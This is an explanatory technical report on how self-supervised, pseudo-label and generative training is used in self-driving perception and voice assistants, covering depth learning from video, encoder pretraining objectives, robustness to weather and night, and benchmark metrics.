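# Self-supervised and generative training in autonomous vehicles and voice assistants: how it works and how reliable it is

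## How cars and voice assistants learn from unlabelled and generated data

Self-driving cars and voice assistants both turn sensor data into actions. A car's computer uses camera images, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) to control steering, braking and acceleration. An assistant such as Amazon's Alexa responds to sound from a microphone by answering a question, playing a song or switching off a lamp. Machine-learning models do most of the processing. Engineers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, instead of writing rules for recognising a cyclist or the word "kitchen".

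Training examples used to come mainly from people, who drew boxes around vehicles or typed out recordings. Developers now also use unlabelled recordings, labels from other models, and computer-generated scenes and voices. This material is cheap and plentiful, but there is only scattered evidence on whether the resulting systems work reliably in fog, in an unfamiliar city or with an unfamiliar accent.

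### Why human labels are the bottleneck

An annotator labels a driving recording by fitting a three-dimensional box around each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist to mark its position, size and heading. Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026) say in *Drones as Annotators* that this work is costly, needs substantial expertise and holds back the growth of driving datasets. *ToosiCubix* (2025) proposes a way to draw these boxes from a single camera image and reports that it takes about 70 seconds per vehicle. At that pace, labelling 40,000 frames with ten vehicles each would take about 7,800 hours without shortcuts such as carrying a box over from one frame to the next.

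*Forging Spatial Intelligence* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of pretraining for autonomous systems, lists 40,000 frames for nuScenes, one of the standard research datasets, and 230,000 annotated frames for Waymo's open dataset. It also lists PhysicalAI-AV, a 2025 collection of 310,895 clips with no object boxes, which gives an idea of how much faster recordings accumulate than labels.

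Speech developers face the same imbalance. *UniSpeech at scale* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reported that companies usually train recognisers for well-resourced languages on tens of thousands of transcribed hours. Its own baseline, at Microsoft, used 65,000 hours of US English. Few languages have that much transcribed speech. *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription* (2026) points out that unlabelled speech exists in many more languages and from a much wider range of speakers. Developers therefore have reason to use unlabelled data for its coverage as well as its price.

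### Supervised, self-supervised and generative training

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with the correct output, supplied by a person. A driving example pairs a lidar scan with hand-drawn boxes, and a speech example pairs a recording with its transcript. The model produces its own output, a formula called the loss measures how far this output is from the correct one, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

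Self-supervised learning keeps this procedure but computes the correct output from the data itself. Engineers can delete part of a lidar scan and train a model to fill it in, using the deleted points as the answer. The best-known example in speech is *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), by Baevski, Zhou and colleagues at Facebook AI. It hides stretches of encoded sound and trains the model to choose which of several candidates belongs in the gap. This first stage, pretraining, produces an encoder, the part of a model that turns raw sensor data or sound into numerical features. In the second stage, fine-tuning, engineers adjust the model for a specific task using a smaller labelled set. After pretraining on 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech and fine-tuning on just ten minutes of transcribed speech, wav2vec 2.0 got 4.8% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings and 8.2% on harder ones.

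Ten minutes of transcribed speech is an extreme case, and the gain can't be assumed to carry over to a commercial recogniser. The benefit of self-supervised pretraining shrinks as transcribed data grows, so Wang and colleagues at Microsoft asked whether any benefit remained at 65,000 hours.

A generative model produces data that resembles its training data. Waymo (2026) describes one that generates camera and lidar recordings of events its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac. A text-to-speech model turns written sentences into speech, which developers can play to users or use to train a speech recogniser. Generative and self-supervised learning overlap because many generative models learn by predicting the next video frame or word, which is a self-supervised target. The *Forging Spatial Intelligence* survey therefore classes generative modelling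 as self-supervised learning. Below, "self-supervised" refers to where the training target comes from, and "generative" to what the finished model produces.

Training on pseudo-labels falls between training on human labels and training without labels. One model, usually a large one too slow to run in a car or smart speaker, generates the labels. A smaller model then trains on them, including the incorrect ones, as though a person had written them.

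### From sensor to steering wheel, from wake word to reply

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, divides the operation of an autonomous system into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. In a car, sensors record the surroundings. Perception models convert the recordings into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, along with lanes and signals. A planning model predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path. Low-level controllers turn the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

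Developers use self-supervised pretraining for the encoder, the first part of the perception stage. They use pseudo-labels and generated scenes to train the object detector that follows it. The driving policy, the model that outputs a path or control commands, often learns by imitating recorded human driving. The route the driver took serves as the target, so no annotator is needed. Developers can also train or test the policy in a learned simulator built on a world model, a generative model that predicts how a scene will develop, usually given the car's own actions. Some companies train the whole chain end-to-end, as one network from sensor input to final output. The network may then have no separate stages for an engineer to inspect.

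A voice assistant constantly runs a small model on the device that reacts only to the wake word, such as "Alexa". After the wake word, a speech recogniser transcribes what the user says, and a language model infers from the transcript what the user wants. Language models do not operate other software by themselves, as Amazon explains in its account of the new Alexa, so another layer converts the request into calls to a lamp, a calendar or a restaurant booking service. A text-to-speech model then speaks the reply.

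In a voice assistant, the speech recogniser's encoder is pretrained on audio without transcripts, and pseudo-labels can replace typed transcripts in training both the recogniser and the wake-word model. The language model is pretrained to predict the next word in text, and a generative model produces the assistant's voice. Newer speech-to-speech models take in and produce audio directly, which removes the transcript, the most convenient place to look for errors.

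In both chains, errors in one stage carry over to the next. A planner cannot brake for a pedestrian missing from its object list, and a language model that works correctly will still switch the lamp on if it receives "on" when the user said "off".

### When conditions differ from the training data

Accuracy measured on one kind of data may not hold on another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it processes in use. To distinguish its main kinds, let x be the input and y the correct output.

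- Changed inputs, or covariate shift: P(x), the mix of inputs, changes, while P(y|x), the correct answer for a given input, stays the same. A pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, but the pixels look different. A new device has the same effect on speech if its microphones colour the sound in a way that the training recordings did not. Hodge and colleagues add a camera that has begun to blur, and a daytime vision model that someone deploys at night.
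- Changed frequencies, or label shift: P(y) changes, while P(x|y), what each kind of case looks like, stays the same. A new city may have more cyclists or more sharp turns. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) imitates this with a driving dataset in which the steering wheel is mostly near centre, by cutting the straight stretches and adding extreme turns.
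- Changed meaning, or concept shift: P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Most of the United States allows a right turn at a red light after a stop; New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as above, but the York review also gives the example of a class that is new to the model.

Real cases usually fit more than one category. An accent mostly changes the inputs, but it can also change what a sound means, so a recogniser trained on American speech may transcribe a New Zealander's "pen" as "pin". York researchers classify a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain as a case of changed inputs, because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ, but driving on the left also changes which action is correct. The distinction matters particularly for unlabelled data,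 because more unlabelled images can prepare an encoder for fog but cannot show that a different rule applies at a junction that looks the same.

Ordinary changes in driving conditions can cause shift. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared road-test data from one week to the next and found more U-turns after a route change, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that slowed the test car. Changes like these can alter a test score even when the software stays the same. After the researchers corrected for the changed mix of driving situations, their estimates for two later periods were off by 0.96% and 0.50%.

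### Scoring transcripts and detections

The standard measure for speech recognition is word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number actually spoken. Suppose a user says "turn off the lights in the kitchen" and the recogniser outputs "turn on the light in kitchen please". It has substituted "on" for "off" and "light" for "lights", deleted the second "the" and inserted "please". That makes four errors in seven spoken words, or 57%. Only "on" for "off" reverses the command, but the formula weights all four errors equally. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

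Scores also depend on which errors are counted. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison that covered 86 recognisers by March 2026, removes punctuation, capital letters and filler words before counting errors. Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average word error rate on English clips of up to about 30 seconds, at 5.42%. It scored 9.73% on longer recordings, but the two tests use partly different material, so length alone may not account for the gap. The short clips come from audiobooks, podcasts, meetings, talks and parliamentary speeches, none of which resembles someone calling to a smart speaker over a running tap.

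Object detectors are usually scored by average precision. A detection counts as correct if it lies close enough to a human-drawn box. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Suppose a scene has four cars and a detector reports four, in descending order of confidence: correct, correct, false, correct. Precision is 1 when it finds the first car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The fourth car is never found and counts as zero. In its simplest form, average precision is the mean of these four values, about 0.69. *AutoExpert* (2025), a benchmark for automatic lidar labelling, follows a common convention of averaging the result over object classes and over distance thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A companion measure, the nuScenes detection score, also counts errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes.

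The human-drawn boxes also contain errors. A rotating lidar takes up to 100 milliseconds to sweep the scene, but annotators place every box at a single reference time. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows a box in one well-known dataset that fits laser points recorded 20 milliseconds too early. A car at 30 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in that time, which is more than the strictest threshold above. A model trained without human boxes can therefore score lower for placing a box correctly.

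### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop testing, a driving policy generates a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and testers measure how far it is from the path the human driver took. The policy's output does not affect the recording. In closed-loop testing, in a simulator or on a road, the policy's actions change what happens next, so after a small drift towards the kerb, the next decision starts from the car's new position.

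Open-loop tests are cheap to run and repeatable, but they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake, according to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they also tend to penalise valid alternatives. For example, a policy gets a lower score if it passes a parked van a little earlier than the human driver did.

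*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, by Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch (2026), compares published scores for driving policies that had taken both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven policies, distance from the human path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. A negative correlation is expected, since lower distance is better, but with so few policies this one is indistinguishable from chance. The policy that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, correlated much more strongly with the driving score, at 0.90 across eight policies.

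Seven or eight policies is a small sample, and the closed-loop scores depend on the simulator's own rules. SafeDrive had the best collision record in the NAVSIM test but finished fifth of eight in closed loop because, according to the study, it was penalised for driving too slowly. Some operators would accept slower driving in exchange for fewer collisions.

Word error rate is also an open-loop measure. It is calculated on fixed recordings, so it doesn't capture what happens after an assistant mishears, when users repeat the request more loudly or in other words.

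### Research models and products

Researchers test the effect of a training method by training two models that differ only in that method, then testing both on the same data. Almost all the evidence about training methods comes from these comparisons, which use research models and public datasets. Crash reports, recalls and product tests cover systems in public use, but the makers of those systems seldom publish such comparisons or enough detail for others to run them. This makes it hard to tell how much a product's performance is due to its training method, which is known as the attribution problem. The amount makers disclose varies by product.

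- Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 US cities by September 2026, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026); Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* sets out the parts of its Waymo Foundation Model but gives no figures for what each training method contributes.
- Tesla offers driverless rides in several US cities, and its AI chief has described its end-to-end network and neural simulator in a conference talk and a social media post, which Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported.
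- Comma, which publishes the code of its driver-assistance software openpilot, presents the release *openpilot 0.11* as the first robotics agent trained entirely in a learned simulation.
- Amazon, which opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026, as TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) reported, names the language models behind it, but its technical account contains nothing on how it trained the speech recogniser.
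- OpenAI has released the parameters of its speech recogniser Whisper, though not the training recordings, and about a third of the open models on the *Open ASR Leaderboard* build on Whisper's encoder or design.

Even with a shared benchmark, it is hard to tell why some systems perform better than others. Closed commercial recognisers lead the leaderboard on long English recordings, and Srivastav and colleagues write that the exact reasons are unknown, though they suggest fine-tuning on particular kinds of material as a possible one. The causes of road incidents are even harder to trace. When a car is reported to have struck an obstacle in fog, the cause may be an encoder with too little fog in its training data, a wrong pseudo-label, a planner that misjudged the gap, or a dirty lens.

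## Learning depth from unlabelled driving video

A single image does not show how far away an object is, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can cover the same pixels. In video from a moving car, nearby objects shift further between frames than distant ones. Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video*, used this difference to train a network to estimate depth, the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Their method needs only footage from one moving camera, without distance labels.

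### Predicting one frame from its neighbour

The method trains two networks together. Each training step has five parts:

1. The depth network takes one frame, the target, and predicts a depth for every pixel.
2. The pose network takes the target and a neighbouring frame and predicts how the camera moved and turned between them.
3. The software places each target pixel in space at its predicted depth, applies the predicted camera motion and calculates where that point should appear in the neighbouring frame.
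4. It copies the colour at that position back to the target pixel. Repeated for every pixel, this gives a re-rendered target frame made from the neighbour's colours.
5. It compares the re-rendered frame with the real one and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.

The usual formula for part 3, which appears in the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), is:

p′ ∼ K · T · D(p) · K⁻¹ · p

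Here p is a pixel in the target frame, D(p) its predicted depth and p′ its position in the neighbouring frame. K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, so K⁻¹p is the direction in which the camera sees the pixel. Multiplying by D(p) gives a point in space, T applies the camera's motion, and K projects the point onto the neighbouring frame.

A wrong depth usually makes the software fetch the colour of some other part of the scene. The photometric reprojection loss measures the resulting mismatch. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, used this version for their model Monodepth2, which later studies often take as their baseline:

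pe(a, b) = (α/2) · (1 − SSIM(a, b)) + (1 − α) · |a − b|, with α = 0.85

Here a is the real frame and b is the re-rendered one. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the two frames for brightness, contrast and pattern. It equals 1 when the patches are identical. The last term is the difference in pixel colour. Monodepth2 re-renders the target from both the previous and the next frame and keeps the smaller error at each pixel, because a stretch of kerb that a van hides in one frame is often visible in the other.

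Colour matching cannot settle the depth of a blank wall, where many distances fetch the same colour. A smoothness term helps by penalising changes in depth, except where the image has an edge:

Lₛ = |∂ₓd*| · exp(−|∂ₓI|) + |∂ᵧd*| · exp(−|∂ᵧI|)

I is the image, d* is inverse depth divided by its average over the image, and ∂ₓ and ∂ᵧ are the horizontal and vertical differences between neighbouring pixels. At a strong edge in the image, the exponential factor is close to zero, so a jump in depth there adds little to the loss. Monodepth2 adds this term to the photometric loss with a weight of 0.001.

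After training, the depth network works on single images without the pose network. On KITTI, a set of drives recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Monodepth2's depth estimates differed from the lidar measurements by an average of 11.5% of the measured distance. This mean relative error was 18.3% for an updated version of Zhou and colleagues' model and 7.2% for the best model in the comparison trained on measured depths.

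### Why the scale is unknown

A camera that moves 1 metre towards a wall 20 metres away records the same images as one that moves 2 metres towards a wall twice as large and 40 metres away. *Mining Supervision for Dynamic Regions in Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) explains that multiplying every depth and the camera's movement by the same constant doesn't change how well the images match. Training on video alone can therefore recover depth only up to an unknown scale factor.

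The 11.5% figure excludes errors in overall scale, because Godard and colleagues rescaled each predicted depth map to match the lidar's median depth before scoring a model trained on single-camera video. A car that relies on cameras without lidar cannot correct its depth maps this way.

The car's speed can supply the missing scale factor. *3D Packing for Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) adds an optional training loss that uses the camera's measured velocity. Two cameras a known distance apart also fix the scale, so Godard and colleagues did not rescale the depths from models trained on these stereo pairs.

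### Why a moving car appears at the wrong distance

The re-rendering step assumes a static scene in which only the camera moves. This assumption fails in traffic, and the resulting error follows from the geometry that *Dynamo-Depth* (Sun and Hariharan, 2023) sets out for a camera moving straight ahead.

Take a tail light at distance Z and sideways offset X. With the focal length set to 1, it appears at x = X/Z in the image. If the light is stationary and our car approaches at speed V, its image moves outwards at a rate of xV/Z. If the car ahead is itself driving away at speed v, the gap closes at only V − v, and the rate is x(V − v)/Z. Training treats the light as stationary, so the loss is lowest at the depth Z′ that gives the observed rate:

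xV/Z′ = x(V − v)/Z, and therefore Z′ = Z · V/(V − v)

The table applies this to another vehicle 50 metres away while our car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), assuming the pose network has estimated our car's motion correctly.

| Speed of the other vehicle | Depth that fits the video |
|---|---|
| Parked | 50 m |
| 10 m/s, same direction | 100 m |
| 15 m/s, same direction | 200 m |
| 20 m/s, same direction | infinite |
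| 10 m/s, oncoming | 33 m |

When the car ahead moves at the same speed as the camera, it stays in the same place in the image, as a distant mountain would. Godard and colleagues describe the resulting "holes" of infinite depth in depth maps. Overestimating the distance to a car ahead is dangerous because a planner given a distance of 100 metres when the true distance is 50 will brake late.

The motion of other cars in the training video can distort the network's depth estimates, even though the finished network sees only one image. The errors during training would tend to average out if cars moved unpredictably, but Sun and Hariharan point out that a car seen from behind is usually travelling in the same direction as the camera at a similar speed, and one seen from the front is usually approaching. A network can learn to recognise the back of a car and assign it a large depth, because that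 lowers the loss. They report that even the best methods at the time had at least four times as much error on moving objects as on the static background.

### Remedies for moving objects

Monodepth2 uses auto-masking, which leaves a pixel out of the loss unless the re-rendered frame matches the target better there than the untouched neighbouring frame does. If a pixel fails this test, it probably shows something moving at the same speed as the camera, or the camera has stopped. On KITTI, removing auto-masking raised the mean relative error from 11.5% to 12.0%, and raised a squared version of the error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, by about a fifth.

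Auto-masking handles the last case, where the depth is infinite, but not the car doing 10 m/s. That car grows in the image, and a depth of 100 metres fits the growth well, so its pixels pass the check. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Perception* (2021) notes that the mask also does not handle oncoming vehicles. Where the mask works, it removes training signal without replacing it. In *DO3D*, Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue that a model cannot learn to handle moving objects properly if training discards them.

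Motion segmentation methods try to keep these pixels and account for their movement. Sun and Hariharan's system uses one network to predict the three-dimensional motion of every point and another to mark which pixels move independently of the camera. Because depth networks learn the static background first and the false depths of cars only later, the researchers stop depth training early while the motion networks start training. This cut the relative error on moving objects by up to 68% on nuScenes and Waymo's open dataset. Gains elsewhere have been smaller. Wu and colleagues, for example, model each object's overall movement plus local deformation, such as a pedestrian's swinging legs, and report that the typical error in foreground regions fell from 4.81 to 4.74 metres.

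It is still hard to estimate the distance of a vehicle travelling exactly along the camera's line of motion, because it moves through the image just as a stationary object at another distance would. *Mono-Stixels* (2019) points out that geometry alone cannot detect such vehicles, so it uses object types and the fact that vehicles stand on the road. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth and Ego-motion Learning with Structure and Semantics* (2019) learns a typical height for each category of object, which prevents the model from placing a visible car infinitely far away. Size is a weaker guide to distance for an object that fits no category, such as a load that has fallen off a lorry.

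Another approach estimates depth without comparing two moments in time. *3D Scene Understanding Through Local Random Access Sequence Modeling* (2025) uses a generative model to predict how pixels would shift if the camera moved upwards, then calculates depth from that shift. The approach matched earlier self-supervised methods on static scenes and did much better with moving objects, but the tests used indoor recordings.

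Measuring the camera vehicle's speed V fixes the scale but leaves the other car's speed v unknown, so the system still places the car at 50 metres at 100. Stereo cameras remove this ambiguity because they photograph the car from two positions at the same instant, as *Every Pixel Counts ++* (2018) shows for a car driving ahead at the same speed. Lidar measures the car's distance directly. Both require specially equipped vehicles to collect the training data, which gives up part of the advantage of learning from any dashcam. Lidar can also produce anomalous returns in rain and fog, as *MetricAnything* (2026) describes.

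### Night, rain and reflections

The photometric loss also assumes that a point keeps its colour from one frame to the next. At night, the car's headlights move with it and change the brightness of whatever they fall on. The reflection of a street lamp in a wet road moves as though the lamp were below the surface. Glare can saturate pixels, leaving no detail to match. Godard and colleagues show Monodepth2 failing on reflective, distorted and colour-saturated areas.

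A low photometric loss is therefore weak evidence that a predicted depth is right. In *RoSAMDepth*, Gao, Ning and colleagues (2026) multiplied the predicted depth of a car by factors from 0.25 to 4 and found that the error rose only in scattered places. Most of the area inside the car's outline still matched, because one patch of paint looks much like the next. The smoothness term does little to correct this, since a wrong depth map can also be smooth.

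*RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of these weaknesses. The researchers applied 18 simulated corruptions to KITTI images, covering weather and lighting, blur and sensor faults, and noise and compression. Each was applied at five levels of severity, which produced 62,730 test images. The researchers tested 32 self-supervised models on these and another 10 on a similar indoor set. Their error score averages the mean relative error with the share of pixels whose depth is wrong by a factor of 1.25 or more. Monodepth2's score roughly doubled, from about 0.12 on clean images to 0.256 on corrupted ones. The high-resolution version of MonoViT, which uses a transformer (a network design that relates distant parts of an image), had the lowest corrupted score among models trained on single-camera video, at 0.187.

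Kong and colleagues also found that models with more parameters were not more robust, and that training Monodepth2 on stereo pairs made it less robust. Monodepth2's error under weather and lighting corruptions was 46% higher without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fine-tuning on one corruption improved results on that corruption but could worsen them on others. The benchmark tested corruptions only one at a time, though a real drive can easily combine darkness, rain and motion blur.

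The original method does even worse on real night recordings. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, Monodepth2's mean relative error on nuScenes was 13.3% by day, 15.7% in daytime rain and 24.2% at night. On Oxford RobotCar, another driving dataset, it rose from 12.1% by day to 39.1% at night.

Gao and colleagues' own model learns from pseudo-labels made by a teacher model that was trained on synthetic images. They use Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, to give less weight to whole objects whose pseudo-labels look unreliable. The depth model's error was 11.7% by day and 17.4% at night on nuScenes, and 10.1% and 10.7% on RobotCar. The gap between day and night almost closed on RobotCar but not on nuScenes, perhaps partly because the model trained on 19,162 night images from RobotCar and only 2,551 from nuScenes.

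### Large pretrained depth models

Developers train recent depth models on images from many sources and apply them to new places without further training. Depth Anything learned from a very large, only partly labelled image collection. In *OpenDepth*, Zhang, Li and Yang (2026) instead started from a generative image-editing model, reasoning that such a model can already change a scene's appearance while keeping its layout. They fine-tuned it on about 79,000 images with known depths, mostly from computer-rendered scenes, and paired each image with a darkened and degraded copy. This training doesn't involve matching video frames, so the static-scene error does not arise.

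The table gives mean relative errors, in per cent, from their tests. DynaDepth is an earlier self-supervised model, and the tests used a small version of Depth Anything V2.

| Model | KITTI, clear | KITTI, simulated snow | Real rain | Real fog | nuScenes night | RobotCar night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaDepth | 8.5 | 33.8 | 23.9 | 14.4 | 38.1 | 51.2 |
| Depth Pro | 6.8 | 19.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 21.8 | 23.7 |
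| Depth Anything V2 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 23.9 |
| OpenDepth | 6.3 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 17.0 |

DynaDepth and Depth Anything V2 are almost equally accurate on clear images, but in simulated snow DynaDepth, the older model, has three times the error of Depth Anything V2. Depth Anything V2's broad pretraining probably accounts for much of the gap, though the two models also differ in design. Night remains difficult even for OpenDepth, whose depth estimates were wrong by a factor of 1.25 or more for nearly a fifth of pixels on nuScenes at night.

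Differences in scenery complicate comparisons between columns. For example, Depth Anything V2 had a higher error on cloudy drives (15.1%) than on rainy or foggy ones from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues also aligned every prediction to the true depths before scoring it, so the results do not show whether a model gets distances right in metres. Although the scoring differed, Gao and colleagues' 10.7% error on RobotCar at night suggests that training on local night footage can still beat a general model.

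Other recent results are mixed. In *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), general models that predict depth in metres scored nearly the same across lighting conditions, while models trained only on the dataset's recordings sometimes produced an almost featureless depth map at night or in rain. In cluttered streets, those models detected objects but misjudged their distance by a factor of 1.5 to 2. *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (2026) found that large pretrained models sometimes missed prominent objects in KITTI scenes that its smaller self-supervised model captured. An average over all pixels can hide such an omission, because a pedestrian covers only a small part of the image.

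### Depth networks in products

There is little public evidence about depth networks in cars on sale. Teslas have crashed in poor visibility, which makes it hard to estimate depth from cameras, but as with other crashes, it is difficult to tell whether depth errors were the cause.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Comma's autonomy team, 2025) states that openpilot 0.8.15 used a steering model trained in a simulator that re-rendered recorded frames from depth maps, and that version 0.9.0 extended this to speed control. It lists inaccurate depth, the assumption of a static scene and night-time lighting among the simulator's weaknesses. It does not explain how the team produced the depth maps, so they may or may not have come from self-supervised training.

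## Pretraining camera and lidar encoders without labels

A depth network learns a single task from unlabelled video, whereas an encoder can supply features to an object detector, a lane detector and the driving policy at the same time. Developers commonly start with an encoder trained to classify ImageNet's labelled photographs, then fine-tune it on driving data. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't need those labels, and the choice of training target affects which details the features keep. If an encoder discards the colour of a traffic light, a planner that receives only the encoder's features cannot recover that colour.

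### Matching two views of the same scene

In contrastive training, the software makes two views of each image, for example by cropping it twice and altering the colours. With lidar, it can pair a cluster of laser points with the camera pixels that show the same surface. The encoder learns to give both members of a pair similar features and to give other examples different ones. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is:

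L = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)/τ) ]

Here z is the feature vector of one view, z⁺ is that of its partner, and s measures how similar two vectors are. The sum covers the partner and all the other examples in the batch. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. If τ is 0.07, the partner has a similarity of 0.8, and each of 100 other examples has a similarity of 0.5, the fraction is 0.42 and the loss is 0.87. Raising the partner's similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.29.

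The encoder learns to keep features that distinguish one example from the rest of the batch and to discard features that change between the two views. Strong colour changes therefore weaken the difference between its features for red and green lights, and mirroring does the same for left and right arrows. The loss also pushes apart the features of two pedestrians in different images, although a detector needs those features to be similar.

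Self-distillation, the method behind Meta's DINO family of encoders, avoids comparing different images. It trains a student network to match a teacher network, whose parameters are a slowly updated average of the student's own:

L = −Σₖ pₜ(k) · log pₛ(k)

The teacher and student networks assign each view probabilities pₜ and pₛ, respectively, over unnamed categories k that emerge during training. Both networks could reach a low loss by giving the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. DINO prevents this by subtracting the teacher's average output from each of its outputs and making the teacher's probabilities more peaked.

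The student often receives a small crop while the teacher receives a larger one, so the student must learn to match a wheel to the car it belongs to. This favours features that identify objects but does little to make the encoder record an object's size in the image, because the same car has to match at different magnifications. Later versions add targets for individual patches, which preserve more local detail. Without such detail in its features, a detector could recognise a lorry correctly but misplace it by several metres.

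### Filling in what is hidden

A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides much of an image, often three quarters of it, and trains the network to reconstruct the missing patches from the rest:

L = (1/|M|) · Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖², summed over the hidden patches M

A camera encoder can be trained by reconstructing hidden image patches, with a loss that compares each predicted patch with the original. Lidar versions reconstruct deleted points or predict which parts of space contain something. This training teaches the encoder about layout, surfaces and texture. But the loss counts every patch equally, and in an image of 196 patches a distant pedestrian may fill only one. A network can leave out that pedestrian and still reconstruct the scene well on average, so the encoder may give a detector weak features for small or distant objects.

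A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the features of the missing part instead of its pixels. I-JEPA does this within single images. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, predict the features of the next driving frame from earlier frames and the car's movement. In simplified form, their loss is:

L = ‖Pred(zₜ, aₜ) − sg(zₜ₊₁)‖² + λ · R

The features at time t are zₜ, and aₜ is the car's change in position and heading. The stop-gradient sg prevents training from changing the target to make it easier to predict. The penalty R, weighted by λ, guards against collapse. It projects a batch of features onto many random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve, a test that identical features would fail.

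A JEPA does not have to reproduce pixels, so it can ignore fluttering leaves and raindrops. But a cyclist's swerve is also hard to predict, so omitting it from the features lowers the prediction error too. The penalty R keeps the features varied but does not ensure that they include information about the cyclist. A planner that uses these features might then respond late to movements that were rare in the training recordings.

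Zhu and colleagues pretrain a small network that compresses features from a DINOv3 encoder, whose own parameters stay fixed. A policy trained to imitate human driving scored 85.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM's extended driving score with the pretrained network and 80.2 with a randomly initialised one. Their model can also choose a path without a driving policy. It predicts the features that would follow from each of 8,192 candidate paths and picks the path whose predicted features best match a goal image. The chosen paths ended an average of 2.8 metres from the correct position, for goals about 20 metres away. However, the goal image was a photograph taken from the recorded car's future position, and a car on the road would not have such an image.

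*Auto-JEPA* (2026) combines these objectives by training a predictor between frozen visual and path encoders with the contrastive loss above. It scored 91.3 on the original NAVSIM test using only a front camera and no object labels.

### Forecasting future lidar scans

Another objective asks the network where the laser beams will stop a second or more from now. The network divides the surrounding space into small cells and predicts the probability oᵢ that each will be occupied. For a given beam, the expected distance and the loss are:

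d̂ = Σᵢ dᵢ · oᵢ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − oⱼ) and L = |d̂ − d|

Here dᵢ is the distance to cell i, the product is the probability that all nearer cells along the beam are empty, and d is the distance the lidar later measures. A camera encoder can learn from the same target if the training car also carries a lidar.

Forecasting trains the encoder to represent free space, shape and motion, all of which a planner needs. It doesn't directly train it to keep colour or the text on signs, except where they help to predict movement. Brake lights help because a braking car will soon be closer, but a temporary speed limit may not help if traffic in the recordings ignored it.

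Uncertainty about the future can also lead to predictions that match no real outcome. Suppose a van is equally likely to stop, so that a lidar beam hits it at 10 metres, or to turn away, so that the beam reaches a wall at 50 metres. Predicting 30 metres has the same expected loss as predicting 10 or 50, so a planner could receive a faint obstacle spread over an area the van will never occupy. Training also treats faulty lidar returns, such as those in heavy rain, as correct answers.

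### Why pretraining might help in unfamiliar conditions

Unlabelled recordings can cover many more roads, seasons and cameras than a labelled dataset, so an encoder's training data is more likely to include scenes similar to those it encounters in use. Human labels can also encourage shortcuts. If most labelled buses in a dataset are red, a network can learn to identify buses by their colour, which fails in cities where buses are a different colour. Training a network to reconstruct or forecast the whole scene encourages it to encode more than colour.

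However, encoders can also learn shortcuts from self-supervised objectives. For example, two crops from one drive may share a smear on the lens, so the encoder can match them by the smear rather than the scene. Pretraining also can't add a traffic rule that the driving system lacks.

Fine-tuning can also remove some of the benefit of pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning a whole pretrained network with training only a new output layer. Across ten image-classification tests, full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on images similar to the fine-tuning data and about 7 points less accurate on images that differed from it.

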